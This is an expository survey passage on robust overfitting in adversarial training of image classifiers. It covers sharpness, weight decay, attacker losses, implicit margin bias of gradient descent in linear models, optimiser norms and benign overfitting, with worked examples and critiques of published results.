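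Feng and Paudice found that in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, sharpness first rose in the same way, but then oscillated while trending downward. They saw this in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in a vision transformer, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks. Changing the images at random at every step produced curves like those of standard training, so a constantly changing loss does not explain the downward trend.

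The effect also appears in a model with two weights, x and y, and a loss that depends on the product (x + δ)y, where the attacker picks δ between −c and c. Without an attack, any point with xy = 0 minimises the loss, and training ends at x = 0 and a large y, where the sharpness is close to 2/η (η is the learning rate). With an attack, a nonzero y always leaves some loss, so only points with y = 0 are minima. Sharpness there is (|x| + c)², and training ends with x close to zero. The final sharpness is of order η + c², far below 2/η when η and c are small.

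These results need not contradict those of Wu, Xia and Wang, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- Feng and Paudice computed every update from the full training set, whereas the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses small batches, whose noise affects which regions training settles in.
- They used the squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class.
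- They held the attacks fixed when they measured curvature, which Wu, Xia and Wang avoided.
- They kept the step size constant, whereas in the main run of Wu, Xia and Wang the loss sharpened only after the learning rate dropped.

The last difference may matter most, because lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the stability limit 2/η from 20 to 200, if we ignore momentum and batch noise, so training can settle in much sharper regions. The constant-rate runs of Feng and Paudice most resemble the first 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, when Wu, Xia and Wang also found a flat loss. Repeating the full-batch runs with a drop in the learning rate and recording robust test error would show whether the two findings conflict.

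Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a flat loss guarantees robustness only in a local neighbourhood. For the network to stay robust farther out, the loss has to curve sharply at points away from the data. In their experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. The two-class logistic loss shows how this can happen. Its curvature with respect to the output margin is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 on the decision boundary but only about 0.007 at a margin of 5, where the network is confidently right, or −5, where it is confidently wrong.

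### Weight decay

Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with three common values of weight decay. At the best checkpoint, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was 49.5% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 52.1% with 0.0002 and 56.6% with 0.0005. Accuracy on unmodified images was about 86% with all three values.

These results come from the best checkpoints, so weight decay affects peak robustness as well as the later decline. Networks with a smaller weight decay began to overfit earlier, so Pang and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate before overfitting began. A weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness. The larger weight decay also produced wider margins around the images in cross-sections of the input space drawn along one attack direction and one random direction.

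Scaling down all the weights of a homogeneous network does not move its decision boundary, so smaller weights alone cannot widen the margins. Any effect of weight decay on the margins must therefore come from changing what the network learns. AWP may act partly in the same way, since Wu, Xia and Wang found that it makes the weights in the deeper layers smaller.

### A different loss for the attacker

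In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker and the trainer use the same loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a basic mistake and the cause of robust overfitting. The cross-entropy loss is a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the classification error. It is an upper bound on that error, so the trainer can soundly reduce errors by lowering it, but an attacker who raises it may not cause any errors.

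Suppose there are ten classes and two possible attacks on the same image. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one rival 9% and the other eight 10% each. The prediction is correct, and the loss is −ln 0.11 ≈ 2.2. The second gives the correct class 49% and one rival 51%. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker that maximises the loss therefore chooses the first attack and misses the adversarial example.

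Their alternative, BETA, runs a separate attack towards each wrong class j, maximising f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), and keeps the perturbation that reaches the highest value. This minimises the output margin. The trainer then minimises the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed input, as usual. The attacker and the trainer now have different objectives, so the game between them is no longer zero-sum.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 46.7% to 39.9% with plain adversarial training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with BETA. In his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey repeats the claim that BETA eliminates robust overfitting.

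The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The plain network's best accuracy was about six points below the 52–53% that Wu, Xia and Wang obtained with a similar network and a 20-step attack, as did Wang, Li and colleagues. Under APGD, normally a stronger attack, the plain network lost only 1.7 points, from 44.4% to 42.6%. Its last checkpoint did better against APGD than against 40-step PGD (39.5%), which is odd if APGD was working properly. BETA also searches towards nine classes instead of following a single path, so it changes how thorough the attack is as well as its objective. Robey and colleagues would need to compare BETA with an equally thorough attack on the cross-entropy loss to show that the objective makes the difference.

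### Where the explanations disagree

Most of these remedies suit several explanations, but a few experiments separate them.

| Experiment | Explanation that predicts little or no robust overfitting | Explanation that predicts it will persist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high learning rate | Balance between trainer and attacker | Memorisation, given enough time | Absent in 200 epochs, present in a much longer run |
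| Stronger attack after the learning rate drops | Balance between trainer and attacker | Label noise | Weaker |
| Two classes | Wrong loss for the attacker | All the others | Present in linear models |
| Flatter loss, equally close fit to the training data | Flatness | Memorisation | No clean test |

In the second experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues raised the training radius above 8/255 after the drop, and robust overfitting weakened. At 12/255, their averaged network reached more than 57% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, but 16/255 reduced robustness. The weaker overfitting counts against a simple version of the label-noise explanation, in which a larger radius makes more labels wrong and so causes more overfitting. Label noise could still play a part if the stronger attack keeps the network from memorising the wrong labels.

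With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the output margin and rises whenever the margin falls, so maximising the loss is the same attack as minimising the margin. The attacker's use of a surrogate loss therefore can't cause robust overfitting in this case. Two-class linear models can still show robust overfitting, so the surrogate loss can't be the only cause, though it may contribute when there are many classes.

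The fourth experiment is the most worthwhile. AWP, weight averaging with distillation and strong weight decay may all change both how flat a network's loss is and how closely the network fits its perturbed training images. Comparing networks at the same robust training accuracy, rather than the same epoch, would show whether flatness has an effect of its own.

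## Margin maximisation in linear models

When Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones, the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell. Both trends follow from how gradient descent trains linear classifiers on linearly separable data.

### The theorem for standard training

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a linear classifier with weights w and no bias term, so that its boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying each input by its label gives z = yx. The output margin of an example is then w·z. The logistic loss over the training set is

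L(w) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−w·zᵢ))

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some w classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent with a small constant step size produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

after t steps, where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. This is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine. It points in the max-margin direction, and its length is 1/γ, where γ is the largest minimum margin that any direction achieves. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. Since ŵ ln t keeps growing, it eventually outweighs the remainder, and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches the max-margin direction.

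The result holds from any starting point. For the logistic loss, the step size must be below 8/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. The loss has no term for distances or for the length of w, so the bias towards a large minimum margin comes from the optimiser.

### Why the closest examples take over

The loss has no minimum at any finite w. If w* separates the data, moving w a little in the direction of w* raises every output margin and so lowers the loss, whatever the current w. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the norm of w, and all the output margins grow without limit.

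Once the output margins are large, ln(1 + e^(−m)) is almost exactly e^(−m), and one step of size η is

w ← w + η Σᵢ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ

Each example moves the weights in the direction of its own z, with a coefficient that shrinks exponentially as its output margin grows. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. When the weights have length 10, the output margins are 10 and 15, and the closer example's coefficient is e⁵ ≈ 150 times as large. At length 20, the ratio is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The update soon depends almost entirely on the closest examples, known as support vectors, and moves the boundary away from them until other examples are equally close.

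In the limit, w is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and every other example lies farther from the decision boundary. Soudry and colleagues point out that these are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine.

The same reasoning explains why w grows logarithmically. If w = ŵ ln t, the support vectors have output margin ln t, so their coefficients are e^(−ln t) = 1/t. Each step then changes w by an amount proportional to 1/t, which matches the growth of ln t from one step to the next.

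### How slowly the direction converges

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction and the shortfall in the minimum margin shrink only like 1/ln t. Because ln(t²) is twice ln t, halving the shortfall means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, 2019) showed that, among a family of losses with different tails, the logistic loss gives the best convergence rate possible with a fixed step size. For the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to ln t/√t. Lyu and Li's schedule applies the same idea to networks by dividing the learning rate by the loss.

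If the max-margin direction misclassifies even one test example, the loss on that example rises as the weight vector w grows longer, so the total test loss eventually rises like ln t even if test error is falling. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A rising test loss is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Longer weights alone cannot produce robust overfitting in a linear model, because robust error depends only on the direction of w.

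### Why the average margin falls

When a unit vector w classifies all n examples correctly, the distance from each example to the boundary is w·zᵢ. The average distance is

(1/n) Σᵢ w·zᵢ = w·z̄

where z̄ is the mean of the zᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·z̄ is largest when w points along z̄, where it equals ‖z̄‖.

Gradient descent from zero weights starts in that direction. At w = 0 every example has the same output margin, so all examples have equal weight in the gradient. The gradient of the logistic loss is then −½ Σᵢ zᵢ, and the first step is a positive multiple of z̄. Later steps give increasing weight to the examples closest to the decision boundary, which turns w away from the mean and towards the max-margin direction.

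The average distance at the end of training therefore cannot exceed the average after the first step. This is true even if the first step leaves some examples misclassified, because counting their distances as positive raises the early average above ‖z̄‖. The two averages are equal only if the mean points in the max-margin direction. However, the average need not fall steadily, and it may rise at first if training starts from large random weights.

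### A worked example

Suppose nine examples lie at z = (3, 0) and one at z = (0, 1). Their mean is (2.7, 0.1), so the first step points along (27, 1). The boundary perpendicular to that direction is about 2.998 from each of the nine examples and 0.037 from the single example, for an average distance of 2.70.

The max-margin direction makes the smaller of the two distances as large as possible. For w = (a, b), the distances are proportional to 3a and b, so the best choice is b = 3a, which gives (1, 3)/√10. All ten examples then lie at distance 3/√10 ≈ 0.949. The minimum distance is about 26 times as large as after the first step, and the average is about two thirds smaller.

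We can also calculate how long this takes, because the nine examples affect only the first weight and the single example affects only the second. With small steps, the first weight grows like (ln t + ln 81)/3 and the second like ln t, where t is now the step size times the number of steps.

| Training time t | Distance of the nine | Distance of the one | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 2.998 | 0.037 | 2.70 |
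| 10 | 2.15 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 10⁶ | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 10¹² | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

Training error is zero from the first step, yet the average margin keeps falling. By t = 1,000 (20,000 steps of size 0.05), the minimum margin has reached 93% of its limit, while the average margin is still 46% above its limit.

Whether the classifier has become more robust depends on the perturbation radius. Robust accuracy on these examples rises from 90% after the first step to 100% in the limit for perturbations of length 0.5, but falls from 90% to zero for perturbations of length 1.

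The derivation explains Wu and Yu's linear experiment without invoking overfitting or a network's limited capacity. Mickisch and colleagues saw a similar trend in deep networks, but the argument does not directly apply there because a deep network's decision boundary can be curved.

### Where the argument stops

The minimum and average margins need not conflict. If the examples lie at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the mean and the max-margin direction both point along (1, 1), so the first step already maximises both margins. Wu and Yu acknowledge that highly symmetric data show no trade-off and claim only that real datasets tend to have one. In the worked example, the conflict arises because most of the data lie in one direction and the closest example lies in another.

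A linear model without a bias term is also a special case. The usual way to add a bias b is to append a constant 1 to every input, and the theorem then applies to the lengthened inputs. But gradient descent then approaches the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the ordinary support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖². For example, if the inputs have one coordinate, with a positive example at 5 and a negative one at −1, the boundary that maximises the minimum distance is the midpoint, 2, which is 3 away from both. Gradient descent instead approaches the boundary given by w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which is at 1, only 2 away from the negative example.

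Whether training reaches the max-margin solution also depends on the optimiser and the loss. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the solution it converged to, but Adam had still not reached the max-margin solution after two million epochs. Losses that decay only polynomially do not lead to the max-margin solution, because examples far from the decision boundary still contribute a non-negligible share of the gradient. The theorem extends to more than two classes with the cross-entropy loss.

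### The loss under attack

In a linear model, an attacker's best perturbation has a simple formula. Within radius ε, the most that a perturbation can lower the output margin is ε times a norm of w, so the adversarial loss is

L_adv(w) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−w·zᵢ + ε‖w‖_*))

For ℓ₂ attacks, ‖w‖_* is the Euclidean length of w, ‖w‖₂. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, because the attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction.

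The norm inside the exponential penalises large weights. Its effect depends on whether ε is smaller than the largest minimum margin the data allow, measured in the norm of the attack. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, showed that below this threshold, growing weights can still drive the loss towards zero, as in standard training. Above it, no linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of the training data, and the loss has a single finite minimum, which is also the minimum of standard training with a norm penalty of suitable strength. The results that follow assume that ε is below the threshold.

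### ℓ₂ attacks lead to the same boundary, faster

An ℓ₂ attack reduces every example's distance from the decision boundary by the same amount, ε, whatever the direction of w. The direction that maximises the minimum margin is therefore the same before and after the attack. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges to this direction, so in the limit it yields the same classifier as standard training.

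The first step of adversarial training also points along the mean z̄, because at zero weights no perturbation changes the loss. In this setting, the average distance still falls from the same starting value to the same limit as it does without adversarial training.

Adversarial training does change the speed of convergence. For weights of length s near the max-margin direction, the support vectors' contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−(γ−ε)s) instead of e^(−γs). The weights therefore keep growing for longer, and early training has less effect on their final direction. Li and colleagues showed that if ε is close enough to γ, the error in the direction after T steps is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for standard training. Reaching this rate requires γ − ε to shrink roughly like 1/√T as the planned number of steps T grows, so one would need to know γ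 in advance.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell twos from nines in MNIST. Adversarial training lowered the loss on unmodified training images faster than standard training did, and the difference was largest in the narrowest network. Nobody has proved that the linear explanation applies to these networks.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied how long it takes until every training example is at least ε from the boundary. They proved that adversarial training by gradient descent needs a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), while standard gradient descent can need exponentially many. Their theorem guarantees a margin of ε but does not identify the classifier's final direction.

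A variant of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that updates only on mistakes, shows where a polynomial bound can come from. Assume inputs of length at most 1, and update only when the attack succeeds on an example:

w ← w + z − εw/‖w‖

Each update moves w by at least γ − ε along the max-margin direction, so after T updates its length is at least T(γ − ε). But each update adds at most (1 + ε)² to the squared length, so the length is at most √T(1 + ε). Both can hold only if

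T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the algorithm stops after at most nine updates, and every example is then at least 0.5 from the boundary.

For standard training, Charles and colleagues use a single example at z = (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c). Standard gradient descent never changes the second weight, which is useless, and can only outgrow it as the first weight increases like ln t. With c = 1 and a step size of 1, reaching a distance of 0.99 takes roughly 1,100 steps, and 0.999 takes about five billion. Adversarial training subtracts a multiple of w at every step, which shrinks the useless weight directly. (Their stated lower bound of exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps is too high. For c = 1 and ε = 0.9 it gives 22,000, but nine steps are enough. The required number still grows exponentially, with 1/√(1 − ε) in the exponent.)

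They also showed that adversarial examples alone do not guarantee fast convergence to a large margin. If a learner collects all the adversarial examples found so far and, in each round, picks an arbitrary linear classifier that fits them, then in the worst case it can keep picking classifiers with a small margin for exponentially many rounds in the number of input coordinates. The fast convergence comes from combining the attack with gradient steps.

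### ℓ∞ attacks lead to a different boundary

Against ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty ε‖w‖₁ depends on the direction of w, so the attack changes which direction is best. The robust max-margin direction is the unit vector, in the ℓ₂ norm, that maximises

minᵢ (w·zᵢ − ε‖w‖₁)

Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges to the max-margin direction of an enlarged dataset, in which each example becomes a cube of half-width ε containing every allowed perturbation of that example.

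For a single example, we get the direction by moving each coordinate of z towards zero by ε, or setting it to zero if its absolute value is less than ε. The table shows the result for z = (3, 1).

| Attack radius ε | Final direction | ℓ₂ distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1) | 3.14 | 2.67 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At ε = 1 the attacker can cancel the second coordinate, so the classifier learns to ignore it. The example is then farther from the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm and slightly closer in the ℓ₂ norm.

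The definition mixes two norms, because gradient descent favours weights with a small ℓ₂ norm while the attack penalises their ℓ₁ norm. For small ε, the robust max-margin direction is close to the ordinary one. As ε approaches the largest minimum ℓ∞ distance that any linear classifier achieves on the training set, the robust direction approaches the direction of that classifier. Adversarial training at a smaller radius therefore eventually makes every training distance larger than ε, but it does not generally maximise the smallest distance. This does not establish whether the direction also classifies test examples robustly.

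### Any constant step size

The proof by Li and colleagues has two weaknesses. It requires step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of input coordinates grows, far smaller than anyone uses, and it bounds the error in the direction only by a multiple of 1/√(ln t). In their 2026 paper, Feng and Paudice removed the restriction and improved the rate. For ℓ∞ attacks and any constant step size, they proved that

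‖w(t)/‖w(t)‖ − u‖ = O(ln ln t / ln t)

where u is the robust max-margin direction. Standard and adversarial training therefore still end in different directions when the steps are large.

The rate is tight, meaning no better one holds for every dataset. Their example has z₁ = (1/2, 1/4), z₂ = (1/2, 1/2) and ε = 1/4. With positive weights, the attack turns these points into (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the robust max-margin direction is (1, 0). The first weight grows like 4 ln t. The second grows like 4 ln ln t, because z₂ keeps increasing it and z₁ never decreases it. The ratio of the second weight to the first must shrink to zero for the direction to converge to (1, 0), but this ratio is ln ln t/ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after 10¹².

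This behavior depends on the coincidence that the second coordinate of z₁ exactly equals the attack radius. If that coordinate were slightly smaller, z₁ would push the second weight back and keep it bounded. Training on typical datasets may therefore converge somewhat faster, though still logarithmically.

A large step size can be harmful even though the direction converges. In standard logistic regression, the loss may rise and fall at first but eventually decreases at every step. Feng and Paudice proved that the adversarial loss may not. For any ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset with one example on which the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss on this dataset rises infinitely many times.

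The example has one coordinate equal to 2 and a huge number of tiny ones, each smaller than ε. If ε = 1 and a tiny coordinate is 0.1, the update to its weight is proportional to 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 when the weight is positive and to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 when it is negative, so the weight keeps jumping across zero. The attacker gains from each such weight whatever its sign, and these small gains add up to more than the progress on the large coordinate.

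The construction is extreme because it needs 1.6 billion tiny coordinates for ε = 1 and T = 100. It shows what can happen in the worst case and does not describe ordinary runs. It also differs from robust overfitting because here the loss rises on the training example itself.

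## Why maximising the robust margin can raise robust test error

Adversarial training of a linear classifier eventually maximises the smallest margin over the perturbed training data. This protects the training examples closest to the boundary, but it can make the classifier less robust on test examples. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a model where every label is correct. In a workshop version, *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*, they note that earlier work had blamed robust overfitting on noise in the data or on non-smooth predictors.

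### One useful coordinate among thousands

In their model, an input has d independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is the sign of the first coordinate. The true classifier is therefore w* = (1, 0, …, 0), and the other coordinates carry no information about the label. In the theory, d and the number of training examples n grow together with d/n fixed.

Donhauser and colleagues minimise the adversarial logistic loss for ℓ∞ attacks plus a ridge penalty, which discourages long weight vectors:

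(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−w·zᵢ + ε‖w‖₁)) + λ‖w‖₂²

As before, zᵢ is the input multiplied by its label. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution's direction approaches the robust max-margin direction, as does that of gradient descent without a penalty. Comparing a tiny λ with a larger one therefore shows the benefit of not driving the loss to zero.

They derived exact formulas for standard and robust test error in the limit, with a radius that shrinks like 1/√d. The formulas have to be solved numerically, and the solutions show lower robust error with a positive λ than as λ approaches zero. Simulations with 1,000 examples showed the same trend.

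In one simulation with d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, Donhauser and colleagues kept lowering λ after the classifier withstood every attack on the training examples. Test error rose substantially, both with and without an attack. Gradient descent without a penalty behaved similarly over 500,000 steps, and test error was lower partway through than at the end. For classification, they showed this benefit of early stopping only in simulation and left a proof to future work.

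An attack can make a correct label wrong by pushing the input across the true boundary. At ε = 0.1, this can happen to the 8% of inputs whose first coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that don't change the first coordinate. Robust error was almost the same, so robust overfitting requires neither wrong original labels nor labels made wrong by the attack.

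They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 MNIST images of ones and threes, after discarding every image that took any of three networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Robust test accuracy was still lower at the end of training than with early stopping. By contrast, Dong, Liu and Shang had found that training only on clear images removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

Deliberately adding wrong labels even lowered the robust error of the classifier trained without a penalty. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier withstands all the attacks on the training set, so training cannot reach the robust max-margin direction. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave lower robust error.

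### From the average margin to the minimum margin

A large λ keeps the weights short and the output margins close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line: ln(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ ln 2 − m/2. Minimising the loss then amounts to maximising the average margin under attack,

w·z̄ − ε‖w‖₁

for a given length of w, where z̄ is the mean of the zᵢ.

In the simulation, the first coordinate of z̄ is about 0.8. Each of the others averages 1,000 random numbers with mean zero, so its typical size is 0.03. The penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight exceeds what a coordinate this small adds to the average margin, so the best solution sets its weight to zero. Only about a dozen of the 7,999 useless coordinates should exceed 0.1 in size by chance and get a small weight. The resulting classifier is very close to w*.

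When λ is small, the weights grow large and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. Judged by its smallest margin, w* is a poor solution, because among 1,000 examples the first coordinate closest to zero is typically about 0.001 in absolute value. The true boundary almost touches that example, and training can move the boundary away from it only by using the useless coordinates.

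This is easy in 8,000 dimensions because the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared length of an input is about 8,000, while the product x·x′ of two different inputs is typically around 90. Adding a small multiple of one example to w raises that example's margin and barely changes the others. But the example has 8,000 nonzero coordinates, so adding it also puts small weights on the useless ones. The absolute values of these weights add up in ‖w‖₁, which makes attacks on every test input more effective.

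Suppose two classifiers both have a first weight of 0.8, and their other weights have a combined Euclidean length of 0.6. Both misclassify 20.5% of unmodified inputs. Robust error at ε = 0.1 is about 40% for a classifier that spreads the other weights evenly over 50 coordinates, but almost 100% for one that spreads them evenly over all 7,999.

The simulations fit this account. As λ fell, the minimum margin under attack rose and the average fell, while robust error rose with the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture the role of sparsity from these measurements but do not prove it. Wu and Yu found the same conflict between minimum and average margins in standard training, but here it also affects how well robustness generalises to test data.

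### When the optimiser and the attacker use different norms

In 100 dimensions, the sparse weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) and the dense vector with 0.1 in every coordinate both have Euclidean length 1. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 can reduce the output margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, which is 0.1 for the sparse vector and 1 for the dense one. An example with a margin of 0.8 therefore keeps at least 0.7 under the sparse classifier but can drop to −0.2 under the dense one. An ℓ₂ attack with the same ε can reduce the margin by at most 0.1 for either classifier.

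Gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small ℓ₂ norm, so it does not favour either of these two vectors. Robustness requires w to have a small dual norm, which is the most that an attack of size 1 can change w·x. The dual norm is ℓ₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ₂ for ℓ₂ attacks. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the norm the optimiser tends to keep small differs from the dual norm.

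They compared versions of steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size in some norm. The ℓ₂ norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ₁ norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. For data that a linear classifier can separate under attack, they proved that each method approaches the solution that is smallest in the method's own norm, among those that give every perturbed example an output margin of at least 1. The proof assumes the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps.

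The table shows the result for the single example z = (3, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5.

| Method | Norm it keeps small | Final direction | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ₁ | (1, 0) | 3.00 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ₂ | (5, 1) | 2.67 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 2.00 |

The differences disappear at the largest ε for which the data remain separable, where all methods end at the same classifier.

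A small ℓ₁ norm doesn't always help on test data, even against ℓ∞ attacks. According to the error bounds that Tsilivis and colleagues derived, it helps most when the true classifier depends on few coordinates. If the true classifier uses most coordinates but each input has few nonzero ones, a small ℓ₂ norm gives the better guarantee.

In simulations with a dense true classifier and dense inputs, coordinate descent and gradient descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. The bounds had predicted little difference for such data, so they do not fully capture the effect.

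Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated exact test errors for Gaussian data in the limit of large n and d. They replaced the ridge penalty with the sum of |wⱼ|ʳ. As ℓ∞ attacks grew stronger, the best exponent r moved smoothly from 2 to 1. The ℓ₁ penalty had an advantage over the ridge penalty when attacks were strong and data scarce.

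### The same optimiser in different networks

The architecture can change which classifiers an optimiser favours. A diagonal linear network can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but it writes each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². Gradient descent on this network favours small values of Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). The smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² that produces a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so gradient descent favours a small ‖w‖₁, which limits how much an ℓ∞ attack can change the model's output. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the norm, but not that this point is the minimum. In their simulations, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was smaller for this network than for the ordinary linear model.

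They then trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell twos from sevens in MNIST, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 points higher on average over three runs. Robust overfitting occurred only with gradient descent. In standard training, the choice of optimiser made little difference.

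This is good evidence that an optimiser's bias can affect robust overfitting, because both networks fitted the perturbed training images completely. However, the linear theory does not predict which optimiser does better. In the linear example above, sign descent gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and its advantage was larger with fewer training images and stronger attacks.

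Common optimisers differ in the same way. As *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) explains, researchers have linked Adam to the ℓ∞ norm and describe Muon as steepest descent in the spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. This difference may be one reason Muon changed robust overfitting in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but they did not test that explanation.

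### When fitting every example is harmless

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarial training can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still reach nearly the lowest possible robust test error. Their inputs have the form x = yμ + ξ, where μ and −μ are the centres of the two classes and ξ is independent noise in each coordinate. If a share η of the labels is wrong, robust test error approaches η under these conditions:

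- The number of coordinates d is at least of order n² ln n, and at least of order n‖μ‖².
- The length of μ grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d.
- The share of wrong labels is below a small constant.
- The attack radius is below both a constant and the largest minimum margin the data allow. For norms close to ℓ∞, it must also shrink roughly like ‖μ‖/d.

With so many coordinates, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Chen and colleagues proved that the losses of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so a few close or mislabelled examples never dominate the updates. The weights remain a fairly even sum of all the examples. The shared direction μ accumulates in this sum, while the noise spreads over too many coordinates to affect a new input much. The class centres also move apart as d grows, whereas in the model of Donhauser and colleagues, many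 inputs always lie close to the true boundary.

Chen and colleagues checked this with 50 training examples, a tenth of them mislabelled. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, robust test error fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, robust test error fell and then rose. Training error was zero in every case.

These conditions are far from those of image benchmarks. For 1,000 examples, n² is a million, far more than the 8,000 coordinates in the simulation by Donhauser and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has fewer coordinates than examples, with 3,072 pixel values per image and 50,000 training images.

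Results for regression, where a model predicts a number, are less favorable. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that no method that fits noisy training data exactly can achieve the best possible error under attack. The attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training input, where the model reproduces that example's noise. If 100 training inputs are within reach and the noise is standard normal, the largest error among them is typically about 2.7. More training data can make this worse by bringing more noisy examples within reach.

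*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, where fitting the noise can be harmless on unmodified inputs but leave the model vulnerable to attack. Neither result contradicts Chen and colleagues, because a classifier only has to put each training example on the correct side of the boundary.

### Early stopping in linear regression

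For linear regression, one can calculate robustness along the whole path of gradient descent. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, did this for standard training on unlimited Gaussian data. Starting from zero, the weights at time t are

w(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ)) w₀

where w₀ is the true weight vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The final weights w₀ predict unmodified inputs as well as possible, but their length can make them vulnerable. Under ℓ₂ attacks, stopping at the best time gives an error at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can reach. If the input coordinates are independent and have equal variance, it gives exactly the lowest error.

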